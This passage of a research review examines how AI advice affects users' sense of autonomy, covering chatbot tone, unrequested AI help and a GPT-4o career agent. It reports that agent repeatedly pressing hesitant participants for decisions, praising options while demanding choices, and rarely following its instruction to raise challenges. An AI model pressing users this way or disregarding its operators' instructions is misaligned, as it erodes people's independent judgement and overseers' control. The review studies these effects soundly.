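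People with stronger values were more likely to refuse a consultation or a draft. Many people are evidently happy to hear an AI's reasons but want to make the decision themselves. Wanting the final say doesn't show how much ownership they would feel after an argument. However, Park and colleagues cite separate research in which restricting people's choices lowered their perceived autonomy even when it improved their performance.

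### The same advice, said differently

Of these studies, Cox and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring the sense of autonomy, because it asked people how far a chatbot's message threatened their freedom. The 158 participants imagined intending to do something inadvisable, such as ordering fast food or watering plants with a hosepipe, and told a chatbot so by pressing a scripted button. The chatbot replied in one of three styles:

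- *Direct.* It told them what they should not do and what they should do instead.
- *Polite.* It made a suggestion, sometimes after saying that it respected their choice.
- *Verbal leakage.* It let slip its disapproval, as if by accident, and then corrected itself with a milder suggestion.

The direct style provoked the most resistance and persuaded people least. The polite style reduced anger and the sense of threat and was generally the most persuasive, but people found it dull. The slips of the tongue provoked some reactance, as well as surprise and amusement, and fell between the other two styles in persuasiveness.

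The results suggest that manner matters, but the direct and polite styles also differed in how much explanation they gave. A typical direct message was "You should not use a hosepipe", with an instruction to use a watering can. Some of the polite messages added a reason, for example that public transport would reduce the person's carbon footprint. Participants may therefore have felt less threatened by the polite messages partly because some gave reasons, as the respect view would predict. Separating the effect of politeness from that of explanation would require testing blunt messages with reasons and polite ones without.

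People felt less threatened by the polite chatbot, and it influenced their intentions more. If a polite tone makes an officer more likely to accept the same bad argument, the officer will judge less independently despite feeling more autonomous.

Explicitly reminding people that they can refuse may also make a challenge feel less threatening. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people made a direct request and then added that the other person was free to decline. This seemed less threatening than a plain direct request or a polite one, and more people complied. For an admissions model, a button labeled "keep my rating" could make a challenge feel less like pressure, but it might also make the challenge more persuasive.

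It isn't clear whether making an AI seem more like a person would reduce reactance. Cox and colleagues cite one study in which commanding advice about diet provoked less reactance when it came from a robot with gestures and expressions than when it came as text. In another, about saving energy and similar topics, a more humanlike source provoked more reactance, especially if it used controlling language.

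### Help nobody asked for

An AI's timing can also make it seem intrusive. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, studied *self-threat*, which arises when an event challenges someone's view of themselves as good or successful. In the first experiment, full-time workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, they either asked for help with ideas or received an unprompted offer of help from a colleague or ChatGPT.

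Across two experiments, with 761 and 571 people, unrequested help from an AI produced more self-threat. People were then less willing to accept the help, less likely to say they would use the AI again and less optimistic that it would improve their work. The second experiment compared an AI that offered help and waited for an answer with one that helped without asking. Self-threat did not differ significantly between the two, so asking permission first may not reduce it.

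This fits the complaint of the five participants who felt that Deliberative AI reduced their agency because it prompted them to think instead of waiting for their questions. But the workers in Harari and Amir's scenarios hadn't given an answer for the AI to dispute. They may have felt that the offer implied they were incompetent, which threatens their sense of being capable rather than their freedom to choose. Harari and Amir treat self-threat as distinct from autonomy and suggest that both may operate at once. The scenarios were also imaginary, and a real deadline might make people more grateful for an interruption.

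Whether people asked for advice apparently matters less to their judgement than to their sense of control. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, wrong advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people requested it or it simply appeared on the screen. An officer who asks for a second opinion may feel more in control than one who gets it unprompted, but asking doesn't make them any better at resisting wrong advice.

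### Being asked to decide again

A trial of career advice for young adults shows how pressure can build up without disagreement. Serena Soh and colleagues had participants spend four days choosing a career goal, an obstacle to work on, a set of steps and a picture of their future. Some talked with an agent based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of two samples, those who talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. Both groups wrote about 1,400 words, so the amount of writing doesn't explain the difference.

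Soh and colleagues suggested that writing alone gives people a stronger sense of autonomy, but they did not measure it. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined all 17,930 messages from the trial's two samples to see what the agent had done. The figures below are from the larger sample.

Over the programme, the agent asked each participant about ten times to settle on something. In one exchange, it asked whether reaching out for advice or applying widely would work better for finding a better-paid job. The participant wanted to do both. The agent approved, then asked again which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would reach out first, maybe the following week.

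Participants responded to about 15% of these demands without making a decision, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of the repeated demands produced a commitment, but these commitments were worded with less certainty than others. They averaged 3.8 on a five-point certainty scale, about half a point lower. Participants responded to one in nine repeated demands by describing obstacles or frustration instead.

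Participants who received more demands also reported more doubt at the end. Each additional standard deviation in demands was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, after adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender. Of the 32 such associations tested, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

But this is a correlation among 107 people, and indecision could explain it. Hesitant people got asked again because they hesitated, and they may have grown more doubtful anyway. Adjusting for their initial doubt helps but can't rule this out. The weak commitments have the same problem, since people who have just declined to choose would probably sound unsure whoever asked them. The link was weaker without the day with the most demands, wasn't significant in the smaller sample and had disappeared a month later. Nepal and colleagues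 also predicted that people under more pressure would list more career options and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but neither prediction held.

The agent also rarely challenged anyone, although it was instructed to ask gently challenging questions. It raised a doubt or counterpoint in only 1.2% of its messages, and over half the participants never received one. It offered praise or reassurance in 52%. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether arguments make people doubtful, but it suggests that an AI can press people without arguing with them. Presumably an AI could also avoid pressing people when it does argue, by giving its reasons once and accepting whatever the person decides.

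Self-determination theory offers one explanation for the doubt, which is that people who choose because an agent keeps asking may feel the choice is less their own. Nepal and colleagues add that people tend to treat a machine that talks as if it were a person. An agent can keep asking for a better answer when a form would accept a vague one, and refusing the agent can feel like refusing a person.

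Of the people in the programme, 91% found the activities at least somewhat engaging, so asking whether they liked it would have missed the problem. Doubt is also not always bad. Someone who had settled on an unsuitable career might benefit from second thoughts, and an officer who had misjudged an applicant certainly would.

### What the studies measured

Cox and colleagues asked directly about a threat to freedom. The other studies measured things that may correlate with a sense of autonomy but can also change for other reasons.

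| Study | What it measured | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Open comments, movement towards the AI | Some people's feelings about agency, and the AI's influence |
| Atamer and colleagues | Confidence, views of the AI, willingness to use it again | Liking, and whether people softened their view |
| Hall and Hart | Enjoyment, sense of learning, length and depth of replies | Liking and mental effort |
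| Park and colleagues | Choice of adviser, refusal to use one | Willingness to hear disagreement or give up the final say |
| Cox and colleagues | Perceived threat to freedom, anger, persuasion | Felt autonomy and influence |
| Harari and Amir | Self-threat, willingness to accept help | Whether help makes people feel less capable |
| Nepal and colleagues | Commitment and doubt | How firmly people hold a choice |

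Cox and colleagues' experiment has the most direct measure of people's sense of autonomy, but its participants defended an intention that the researchers had given them, and the chatbot gave advice rather than arguing about a prediction. None of these studies asked people how much the final decision felt like their own after they had exchanged reasons with a model.

### Who speaks first, and how often

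Designers still have to make choices, and the evidence bears on some of them more than others.

Harari and Amir's results favour having the model wait until the officer asks before it opens a discussion. But officers who are wrongly confident have little reason to ask, and Hall and Hart's participants were keener to return to the chatbot that validated them. A university could instead let officers decide in advance when they want a challenge, for example whenever the model's prediction is more than 15 points from theirs. They would then have requested the objection, at least in general terms. No study here tested whether people would still feel they had requested it when it arrived.

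A challenge should feel less like pressure when people can skip it, and research on telling people they are free to refuse supports this. But skipping a challenge can also leave a mistake uncorrected, and most of the design students in Han and Martelaro's study closed some ideas to criticism when they could. One compromise is to show the model's main objection in a sentence and make only the discussion optional, so that people know what they are declining to discuss.

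Nepal and colleagues recommend that an AI ask for a decision only once and accept "I'm not sure" or "a bit of both" as an answer. They also advise against praising an option while asking someone to choose, which the agent did in 45% of its demands. The evidence for these rules is only correlational, but following them has little downside. An admissions officer must eventually choose, so the software could wait until the end to ask for a final rating.

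Writing the rules into the AI's instructions may not be enough. The career agent rarely challenged people even when told to, and did so about as often under earlier instructions that didn't mention it, though it mostly kept to a limit on reply length. Nepal and colleagues therefore suggest rules that software can check, such as a maximum number of demands, and a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session. Their evidence comes from GPT-4o in 2025, and newer models may follow instructions about manner better.

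People's sense of autonomy may depend on whether the AI shows why it changed its view. If the model lowers its estimate from 62% to 53%, it could give the officer's point about the college's marking as the reason. The respect view implies that this should matter a great deal, because it shows the officer that their reasons counted. Some participants who used Deliberative AI were unsure why it had changed its view, but none of these experiments compared an AI that explained its changes with one that didn't. The explanation would also have to be true, because a false one would make the officer feel heard when their point wasn't the reason for the change.

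### Measuring feeling and independence together

A decisive study would record the feeling, the final say and the quality of judgement separately. Researchers could have experienced admissions staff judge a set of past applicants and assign them at random to one of four conditions:

1. They review the file a second time without AI.
2. They see the model's prediction.
3. They see the prediction and one objection with reasons, which they can answer or skip.
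4. They see the same objection, but the model keeps returning to it until they respond.

All participants would make the final decision themselves, so that any difference in how they felt came from the exchange with the model. After each case, they would rate how much the decision felt like their own, how much pressure they felt, and how much they thought the model had influenced them. They would also rate how much they liked the model, so that the researchers could distinguish liking it from feeling autonomous. The researchers would follow up some weeks later to see whether participants still stood by their decisions.

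To measure independent judgement, researchers would vary whether the model was right and how good its reasons were, as they would when testing whether people yield to the better argument. They could also change the tone while keeping the reasons the same, because a politer message adds no evidence about the applicant.

The first condition makes it possible to compare how much officers think the model influenced them with how much it did. Suppose officers who reread the file alone move one point on average towards the model's unseen prediction, while those who get a single objection move eight. The objection then caused about seven points of the change. If the officers who got the objection estimate that the model moved them two points, they feel more independent than they were.

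Suppose people's sense of ownership is as high after a single objection they can skip as after rereading the file alone, but lower after repeated objections. Then the problem is pressure, which designers can avoid. If even the single objection lowers their sense of ownership, there is a stronger case for seeing any challenge as an intrusion. Researchers who only ask people how they feel could also count a design as a success when it leaves people feeling entirely in charge but changes their judgments as much with bad reasons as with good ones.
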